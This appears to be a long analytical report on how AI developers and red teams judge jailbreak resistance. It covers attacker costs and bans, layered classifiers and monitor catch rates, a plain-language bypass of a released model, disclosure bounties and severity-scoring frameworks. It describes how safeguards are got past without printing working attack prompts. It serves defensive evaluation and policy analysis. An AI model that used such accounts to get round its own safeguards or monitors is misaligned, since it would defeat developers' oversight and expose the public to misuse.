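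Defenders of the approach can reply that an hour of expert work is not equally available to everyone. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its red team to develop a similar attack. A novice could hire an expert instead, but would have to find one willing to help and trust that person to keep quiet.

### Exposure to detection

The other replies concern burdens on the attacker that aren't measured in money or hours, above all the risk of getting caught. He and colleagues point out that repeated attempts make the developer more likely to notice an attacker and restrict or suspend the account. The attacker in the earlier example, who spent $88, sent 875 harmful requests. If each carried a 1% chance of losing the account, the attacker would lose about nine accounts. The procedure of Clymer and colleagues accounts for this risk, but FAR.AI's formula does not.

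OpenAI relies on this kind of friction. It says GPT-5.6's safeguards make prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable", and argues that serious biological misuse would probably require repeated help over many steps. It expects cyber attacks to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI writes that the attacker's cost would increase exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

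The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on what happens after a failure. In a task of 50 exchanges where each attempt has a 90% chance of getting through, an attacker who can retry freely needs about 56 attempts on average, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the task. If a single failure leads to a ban and the attacker has to start again, the chance of finishing any one run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the attacker needs about 194 runs on average. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Bans can therefore make narrow jailbreaks nearly useless for long tasks, if the developer detects failures reliably and attackers cannot carry their progress over to new accounts. A universal jailbreak avoids most of this repeated effort, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

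### The value of delay

Safeguards that attackers eventually get past can still give defenders time to prepare. AISI calls the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice an "adaptation buffer". Software companies could use that period to repair vulnerabilities that a new model can find, and governments could strengthen their rules and emergency plans. On this view, a safeguard is hard enough to break if it keeps a capability from most attackers until those preparations are complete, even if a patient team could have broken it from the start.

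The length of the buffer also depends on other developers. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, and that anyone who can download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Its report put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. Once an attacker can do the same harm with an open model, they no longer need to break the closed one.

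## The case for judging how fast breaks are found and fixed

An attacker who gets past the safeguards can keep using the same method only until the developer notices and blocks it. OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their releases partly with this argument. On this view, no red team can cover every attacker, so trust should depend on several layers of protection, usage monitoring, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and quick fixes.

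Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to keep every attacker out. OpenAI concedes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". According to IT Brief UK, the company added at the general release in July that "there is no such thing as perfect security" and that new jailbreaks would follow. Anthropic suspects, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that perfect jailbreak resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider". These statements conveniently excuse failures in advance, but they are probably true, because the UK institute has found universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended models.

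### Several layers

OpenAI's layers act at different moments. The company trains GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests. While Sol is writing an answer, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause the answer until a second check determines whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for dangerous subjects, and a reasoning model then assesses the conversations it flags. Later, OpenAI may review an account's wider pattern of use and restrict or ban the account.

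On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. If each cyber exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who needed five exchanges would get them all through about once in 3,600 tries. But a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor will probably hide the next one too, and the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long hacking tasks. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons, so OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

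### Harm as a rate multiplied by a time

Suppose an attacker whom nobody modelled gets through and does *r* units of harm a day. If the developer needs *D* days to detect the break and *R* days to repair it, the total harm is

*r* × (*D* + *R*)

As an illustration, let *r* be 2, *D* be 10 and *R* be 4. The attacker then does 28 units of harm. Halving the repair time prevents 4 units, while halving the detection time prevents 10, so this developer should work on detection first.

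A developer can use the formula without knowing how many steps ahead an attacker thinks, which makes it attractive for assessing defences against attackers in the tail. But the attacker's skill still affects *r* and *D*, and the developer can't measure either for an attacker it hasn't encountered. It can measure *R* by timing how long its staff take to close the jailbreaks that testers report.

Breaks also recur. If attackers need an average of *b* days to find a new break after each repair, the system is open for a share (*D* + *R*)/(*b* + *D* + *R*) of the time. With *b* at 60 days and a total response time of 14, that share is 19%. Either doubling *b* to 120 days or halving the response time to 7 lowers it to 10%, so a developer in this position can choose whichever is cheaper.

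Speed matters more when a method spreads. Suppose someone publishes the jailbreak, and the harm starts at 1 unit a day and doubles every two days. Stopping it after 7 days instead of 14 reduces the total harm from about 366 units to about 30.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair that took at most 18 days. The US government acted on a reported jailbreak on June 12, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The model was suspended for all users in the meantime, so nobody could exploit the gap. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a drawback the formula doesn't include.

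Developers can't treat every report as an emergency. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 using four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it. Together these give a rough idea of *r* and how fast it might grow. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme and checked that Astra's safeguards still covered the jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

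### Noticing an opponent outside one's model

An attack is hard to detect when it is unlike anything the defender has seen. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of this problem. A player of limited depth can't model a deeper opponent, because the opponent's plans include a model of that player. To follow those plans, the player would have to model itself from outside its own hierarchy, which is impossible in such models. But the player can still notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any type it knows.

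The player runs two checks for each type. The first compares how often the opponent has chosen each action with how often that type would choose it. For example, if the type would make a certain offer 20% of the time and the tolerance is a quarter of that, the opponent must have made the offer between 15% and 25% of the time. The second tests whether the player's own winnings are within the range it would expect against that type.

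If no type passes both checks, the player stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent. It switches to the worst-case defence if one side's gain is the other's loss, and refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game if both sides could gain from cooperating. Refusing hurts both players, but a deeper opponent can foresee the refusal and so has a reason not to provoke it.

Alon and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one game, a sender repeatedly proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects an offer, both players get nothing that round. The deeper sender opened with a fairly high offer and then cut its offers sharply, so that the receiver mistook it for one that chose at random. Rejecting a random sender's offer can't improve the next one, so the receiver accepted almost anything. With the two checks in place, the sender had to vary its offers and make some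 better ones. The ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The other game had two possible payoff tables, and one player could know which applied. A player who bluffed about this could fool a shallow opponent but lost to a deeper one who saw through the bluff. With the checks, the bluffer noticed that something was wrong and began to play honestly, and both players ended with nothing.

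The deeper sender could predict exactly when the alarm would go off, so it used up the offers it liked within the limits and then triggered the alarm on purpose. The checks reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. The tolerances are also hard to set, because a designer can adjust them to avoid false alarms against known types but has no examples of the unknown deceiver to test them on. A mistaken assumption about ordinary opponents sets off the same alarm as a manipulator.

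An AI developer could apply the idea by restricting accounts that resemble neither ordinary customers nor any known kind of misuse, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10,000 of 10 million honest accounts and caught all 50 skilled attackers, only about one in 200 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Staff would have to review the honest ones too, which adds to *D*. The threat of retaliation is also weaker than in the simulation, because an attacker who loses an account may be able to open another, while the simulated sender had only one receiver to exploit.

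### Reports from outside finders

A developer can also learn of a break from someone who has found it and doesn't want to use it. If that person reports it before any attacker finds it, the harmful period may never begin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that most developers make such reporting needlessly difficult. The table shows the situation they describe in August 2026.

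| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5) | Programme open to anyone | No payment or secrecy agreement; finders agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement that applies even after a repair |
| OpenAI (weapons) | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement covering all findings |
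| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | No specific route | Jailbreaks excluded from any vulnerability programme |

OpenAI also has a public safety bounty, but jailbreaks are outside its scope. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI may still reward researchers, case by case, for finding a flaw that directly harms users and has a practical fix.

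Rewards for finding jailbreaks are modest for the work involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its test questions. If the search costs $14,200, the minimum implied by FAR.AI's random search on GPT-5.6 Sol, a researcher would need about a 57% chance of finding the first such jailbreak to break even, leaving aside the smaller awards OpenAI may give for partial success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

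They complain mainly about secrecy. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow a finder who has told one company to warn the others. That company may fix its model in days while the others remain exposed. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Some reports go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

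Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since both find and report jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI. They accept that secrecy is useful before a fix, because a published jailbreak could help attackers. They would let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish each model's time to fix. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that neither policymakers nor the public can currently see how quickly developers respond. Outsiders therefore lack the figures to judge a developer by *D* + *R*.

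### Where quick repair falls short

Some harm is done before any repair can begin, because a developer can't take back instructions that a model has already given. If severe harm takes many steps, as OpenAI argues, the safeguards may still stop later steps. This argument is more persuasive for biology, where an attacker also has to do slow laboratory work, than for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about five hours for the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so an attacker who unlocked that ability could finish long before the 14-day response in the example ended. To stop an attack this fast, the automated layers have to work while it is happening.

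A repair may also close one jailbreak and leave similar ones open. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Kahn that patching the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 "only closes those specific attack instances". If attackers need only one day to find a variant, a system with a 14-day response time is open 93% of the time. Halving the response time lowers this only to 88%. Quick repair therefore works well only if breaks are hard to find. The institute, which had privileged access, often found them within hours.

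Developers can try to fix a whole class of jailbreaks at once. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class using a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time.

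The most skilled attackers may escape notice. Detection can be slow even when no skill is involved. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for example, were off on its contractor platforms for about eleven months. Alon and colleagues argue, however, that a deceiver must eventually depart from normal behaviour to gain anything, as when an intruder posing as an employee opens sensitive files. Staying hidden also limits what the deceiver gains, since the sender in their simulation had to make better offers to avoid the alarm.

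Even so, a patient attacker can accept a lower *r* in return for a much longer *D*. The attacker in the earlier example did 2 units of harm a day and was stopped after 14 days, for a total of 28. An attacker who did only 0.2 units a day and went unnoticed for a year would do 73.

Even without detecting such an attacker, a developer can limit what they gain by keeping the most dangerous abilities from anonymous users. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological help for people and organisations it has vetted, and individuals in the cyber programme must use extra account security to keep access to its most capable models. A skilled attacker would then have to pass vetting under false pretences or take over a vetted account, and also find a jailbreak for whatever remains blocked.

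## Can attackers be ranked on one scale of sophistication?

The calculations so far assume that every attacker has a single level, *k*, and that attackers at higher levels are stronger. A red team that has reproduced level *K* can then draw conclusions about everyone below it. Clymer and colleagues reason this way when they infer that novices will fail where more competent testers have failed.

The inference holds only if stronger attackers can do everything weaker ones can, and if the red team tries simple attacks too. Suppose each new wording of a plain request has a one-in-500 chance of getting past the safeguards. A red team that tries 100 wordings before moving on to cleverer methods has an 18% chance of finding one that works. If 10,000 ordinary users try one wording each, about 20 of them will succeed. The testers' failure is therefore weak evidence about what the users can do, even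 though the testers are more skilled.

A deeper problem arises if sophistication is several abilities, and a tester can be excellent at one but poor at another. No single *K* then describes which attackers the test covers. Both problems are relevant to an episode in June 2026.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic calls the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

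Within three days of the release, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a bypass. The bypass led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris found the technique easy, and it amounts to an ordinary request in plain words. *16th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Moussouris as adding that the researchers turned the model's output into scripts by hand, in several steps. The researchers therefore needed almost no skill with AI models to get past the safeguards, but they did need some knowledge of software security to use the answers.

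The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and that President Trump approved restrictions soon afterwards. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

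The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate case, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in launch week and Anthropic disputed the claim.

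The bypass doesn't contradict the earlier test result, because nobody has shown it to be universal. But the public could not tell from "no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" that a plain request could get past the safeguards. Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements whether the testers had tried anything similar. They may have overlooked it, or they may have seen it work and considered the answers harmless.

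### Two readings of its severity

The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays an account by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official said other models worried the government less because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. The government reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the basis for that suspicion is unclear.

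Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It found in tests that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believes the bypass let through only requests within that margin. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Moussouris calling the government's response "way out of line" with the research report.

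Anthropic looked at the answers the technique had produced, while the government looked at what else it might unlock. Anthropic has the better evidence about the answers themselves, since an attacker gains little from answers that eight other models would give. But that comparison doesn't show how much more the technique might have unlocked. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and code in which someone had deliberately planted new ones. If those vulnerabilities were easy to find, even a far stronger model could not have shown its advantage. Trying the technique on harder code would have been the most informative test, but Anthropic reports no attempt to do so.

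Kahn reports that the bypass resembled the cyber jailbreaks the UK institute found in GPT-5.6. Some of those let the model carry out long hacking tasks, so the resemblance favours the more serious reading. But a similar method does not show that this bypass unlocked as much.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since drafted one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the work includes finding a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. In the draft, an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

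| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work significantly faster, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works within a try or two, with little skill |
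| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds up the scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the calculated rating, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy it is to use.

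Under that rule, the two sides disagreed about what the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers, though they could have agreed that it was easy to find and use. The bypass belongs in band 0 if it gave attackers nothing beyond existing tools, but if it could have given them access to Mythos's abilities, its simplicity makes it much worse.

The draft also separates two kinds of expertise that a word like "sophisticated" combines. Capability gain concerns expertise in cyber attacks, and measures whether the output helps experts or only novices. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

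Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could detect it, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique had worked only on this one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the assessor could still have raised the final rating because so many systems used the software. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would fall into band 0.

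A jailbreak's severity therefore depends on the date as well as the technique. Any ranking of attackers by the harm they could do with a model also depends on the date, because a group that needed the model's help last year may now be able to get that help from a free one.

Adding up the scores also loses information. A jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for ease of weaponization gets the same total as one that scores 1 and 2. If each point triples the risk, both totals multiply it by 27. But the first jailbreak suits attackers who are good at prompting, while the second is also open to people who are not. The total can help a developer decide which report to deal with first, but it does not show who could use the jailbreak.

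### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira's headline does not list discoverability separately, though the Forum may count it towards ease of deployment.

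The clearest change from the earlier draft is who proposes the scale. In June, the Frontier Model Forum listed six member companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named Meta or OpenAI among its partners on the earlier draft. Wider support makes it more likely that two developers will give the same jailbreak the same rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies currently dispute the severity of even established testers' findings.

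The Forum's members still build the models that the scale would rate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written in response to Anthropic's June outline, compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. The writer would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in it.

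Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on one number, because CVSS measures severity without regard to circumstances. Two companies may run the same flawed software, but only one may have exposed it to the internet. For this kind of reason, the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Similarly, the same jailbreak may do little damage in a customer service chatbot but a great deal in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

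### The case for one scale

One number may still be a good summary if the things it combines usually rise and fall together. Examiners face the same question when they give a student a single mark in mathematics. Item response theory, a statistical method behind many school tests, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the method to red-teaming. The model takes the place of the student, each attack is a question, and the model answers correctly by resisting. The chance that it resists is

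P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *θ* (theta) is the model's robustness, *β* (beta) is the difficulty of the attack, and *α* (alpha) is how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. With *α* = 1, a model resists an attack exactly as difficult as the model is robust half the time. It resists 73% of the time if its robustness is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

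With these numbers, a red team can infer how well a model resists weak attackers from how well it resists strong ones, without running the easier attacks. If a model resists an attack of difficulty 3 in 73% of attempts, its robustness is 4, so it should resist an attack of difficulty 0 about 98% of the time.

A common scale would also save work. Once evaluators have estimated the difficulty of many attacks, they can test a new model adaptively, with a harder attack each time it resists and an easier one each time it fails. Stanford AIMS Lab estimates that adaptive tests need a third to a half as many attacks as fixed ones for the same precision. But after a model has resisted several difficult attacks, a tester using this method would have no reason to try an easy one. If the scale is wrong, the tester could then miss a bypass like the one in Fable 5.

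Some results fit a single scale. When models and fields are ordered by how often attacks succeed, the order is very similar for FAR.AI's random program and its experienced red-teamer. Other results fit less well. He and colleagues found that which of two attacks works better depends on whether the attacker can send 5 queries or 100. Repetition can also substitute for skill. The Stanford chapter describes work by Chouldechova and colleagues in which an attacker repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. Sophisticated jailbreaks did about as well.

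Even with a single measure of robustness, the ranking of attacks can depend on the model they target. Suppose attack A has *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, and attack B has *α* = 3 and *β* = 0.5. Against a weak model (*θ* = 0), A succeeds 50% of the time and B 82%. Against a robust model (*θ* = 2), A succeeds 12% of the time and B only 1%. The ranking is the same for every model only if all the attacks have the same *α*.

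### What data would show that one scale fits

To test whether one scale fits attackers, researchers would need to have many kinds of attacker try many models, and record each attempt and its result. They should recruit people with different abilities, such as chemists who seldom use AI and skilled prompters who know no chemistry. If all the attackers have similar backgrounds, their results will agree whether or not one scale fits attackers in general.

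A single scale fits if attackers rank in roughly the same order against every model and in every field, apart from chance differences. For a stricter test, researchers would estimate each attacker's strength from half of the models and use it to predict the results on the other half. If adding a second dimension did not improve the predictions, they could keep the single scale.

The Stanford chapter gives a formula with two dimensions, one for a model's ordinary ability and one for its robustness. The two are only weakly related in the chapter's simulation because the simulated data were set up that way. The UK institute provides better evidence. It found a link between science scores and robustness that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, so a single score for both would mislead. These figures concern models, however, and attackers' abilities may be more closely related.

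*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, now provides public data of roughly the right kind. It reports how often attacks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons succeed against 54 models. Single attempts against Gemini 4 Neon, for example, succeeded 5.7% of the time in chemistry and 6.2% in biology. If the two rates are close for most models, one scale may be enough for these two fields. But chemistry and biology are similar, and developers often use similar safeguards for both, so agreement between them would not show that cyber attacks belong on the same scale. An average for each model also can't show whether different attackers succeeded against different models.

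Errors in grading can make one scale look like two. Most researchers use an AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If *a* is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

(share of real successes it recognises) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose that attacks on two models both succeed 10% of the time, and that the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes. If it also labels 2% of the failures on one model and 15% on the other as successes, the measured success rates will be 10.8% and 22.5%. An attacker whose failures are often mislabelled would then seem especially effective against the second model. Researchers would have to check samples by hand for each model and each kind of attack before concluding that attackers really differ in more than one way.

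Deciding whether to refuse a single request may also require several dimensions. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates each request on five qualities: its technical complexity, how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. Technical complexity is the closest of these to the attacker's sophistication, and it would not be enough on its own to decide whether the model should refuse.

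### Covering a region

One attacker is clearly stronger than another only if they are at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This kind of ranking is called a partial order, and it can leave some pairs unranked. The invented example below has two attackers and two AI systems. System P blocks strange prompts but applies looser checks to requests that look like normal professional work. System Q screens every request strictly by subject but handles strange prompts poorly.

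| | Security specialist | Jailbreak specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise, from 0 to 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Skill with AI models, from 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Success rate against system P | 40% | 5% |
| Success rate against system Q | 5% | 40% |

Neither attacker dominates the other. A red team of jailbreak specialists would report that P is eight times as safe as Q, while a team of security specialists would report the opposite. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by contrast, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against the attacks and the other two models failed, so it was clear which models were weaker. The Fable 5 bypass took little skill with AI, which makes it closer to the security specialist's kind of attack.

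With two scales, a tester covers only the attackers at or below the tester's own grade in both abilities. If each ability has five grades, from 0 to 4, there are 25 types of attacker. The security specialist covers the 10 types with any subject expertise and an AI skill of 0 or 1. The jailbreak specialist also covers 10, but four types are in both groups, so together they cover 16 and miss 9. One of the nine is an attacker with a grade of 2 in both abilities, who is less extreme than either tester. If the two testers work together and share what they know, they may be able to imitate someone with a grade of 4 in both abilities, and so cover all 25 types. They would not achieve this by working separately and handing in separate reports.

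The attackers that a red team misses may therefore be neither rare nor especially sophisticated. Suppose that subject expertise and AI skill each follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. A red team that covers levels 0 to 3 on a single scale misses about 7% of attackers. If the two abilities are independent and the team covers levels 0 to 3 in both, it misses 13%. If it reaches level 3 in AI skill but only level 1 in subject expertise, it misses 48%. With five independent attributes, as many as in the earlier table of attackers' means, a team that covers levels 0 to 3 in all of them misses 29%. The 13% and 29% fall toward 7% as the attributes become more closely correlated, so it matters a great deal whether one scale fits. The team that reaches only level 1 in subject expertise would miss 44% even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated.

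A developer with a fixed budget has to choose which part of the region to cover. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two 50-hour plans, one with 50 testers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks and one with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind. The larger group is more likely to find an unexpected simple bypass, and the experts are more likely to find one that takes many steps. The lab concludes that "neither dominates". Two red teams can therefore report the same number of hours and both find nothing, yet cover different attackers. A developer who wants to combine their results needs to know what kinds of people took part and which simple requests they tried.

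## Can results at tested levels bound the harm from an untested one?

Even if attackers do fit on a single scale, a red team that has reproduced levels 0 to *K* has measured nothing above *K*. Its results can bound the harm from stronger attackers only under further assumptions. Some of these are easy to check, but the most useful ones are not.

### The tested part and the tail

The sum of harm over all levels splits at *K*. The red team's tests cover the first part, and the tail adds

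*N* × [ *p*(*K*+1)*h*(*K*+1) + *p*(*K*+2)*h*(*K*+2) + … ]

to the expected harm from *N* attackers a year. Write *T* for the share of attackers in the tail, and suppose that no attacker can do more than *H* units of harm. Replacing every harm in the bracket with *H* can only make the bracket larger, so

harm from the tail ≤ *N* × *T* × *H*

With 10,000 attackers, a tail of 1% and a cap of 100 units, the tail adds at most 10,000 units.

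Without a cap on harm, results at the tested levels cannot bound the average harm per attacker, even if the number of attackers falls as steeply with level as in a Poisson distribution. Suppose attackers at levels 0 to 3 do 1, 1, 2 and 6 units of harm, and each higher level *k* does *k* times the harm of the level below, which gives 24 units at level 4 and 120 at level 5. At *τ* = 1.5, each level then contributes 50% more to the average than the one before, so the average is infinite. If harm instead stayed at 6 units from level 3 upwards, the average would be about 2.2 units. A red team that covered levels 0 to 3 would get the same results in both cases.

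What the model can do limits the harm it can add, so an evaluator could base *H* on a capability evaluation with the safeguards off. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) gives no support for lowering *H* on those grounds for the strongest models. It measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of five Claude models on five biology benchmarks. The loss shrank as models became more capable, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. The study covers one family of models and uses harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones.

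If stronger attackers can do everything that weaker ones can, and want the same results, then *h*(*k*) is at least *h*(*K*) for every level above *K*. The harm measured at level *K* is therefore a lower bound, not an upper bound, on the harm from each attacker in the tail. If *h*(*K*) is 5 units in the example, 100 attackers in the tail would do between 500 and 10,000 units of harm.

The upper limit also assumes that attackers in the tail don't share their methods. Once one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, the only limit left is *N* × *H*, which is a million units in the example, even if the tail contains only one person.

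### How large the tail could be

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *T*. The table shows how many of 10,000 attackers could be above level 8, depending on what the evaluator knows.

| What the evaluator knows | Most attackers above level 8 |
|---|---|
| The average level is 1.5 | 1,667 |
| The average and the variance are both 1.5 | 260 |
| None of 300 randomly sampled attackers was above level 8 | About 100, with 95% confidence |
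| Levels follow a Poisson distribution with *τ* = 1.5 | Fewer than 1 |

The figure in the first row comes from Markov's inequality. If more than one attacker in six reasoned nine or more steps ahead, the average would exceed 1.5 even if everyone else were at level 0. Knowing the variance, which measures how widely levels spread around the average, rules out the most extreme cases. The Poisson assumption then reduces the limit from 260 to less than one, but nobody has observed enough attackers at these levels to check the shape of the curve.

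The limit from sampling needs no assumption about shape. If a share *T* of attackers are above level 8, the chance that 300 independent draws include none of them is (1 − *T*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *T* is about 1%, so a larger tail would probably have shown up in the sample. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls it the "rule of three": if none of *n* patients has the event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/*n*. To show that no more than one attacker in 10,000 is above level 8, an evaluator would need a sample of about 30,000 with none above that level.

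The same arithmetic limits what a red team can learn from a set of harmful requests that all fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should lower the odds that the harm rate is unacceptable rather than half that level. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 458 clean trials cut those odds to a tenth. If it is 0.1%, 520 clean trials cut them by only 23%. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so Kaur concludes that evidence about very rare harms has to come from something other than larger benchmarks.

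An evaluator could instead use a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a skilled tester would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If this tester fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% harm rate. If the tester would also break 90% of safe systems, a failure provides no such evidence. This favours a few good testers over many more prompts, but the calculation requires both percentages, and evaluators can only guess them for a type of attacker that nobody has reproduced.

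### Attackers who are missing from the sample

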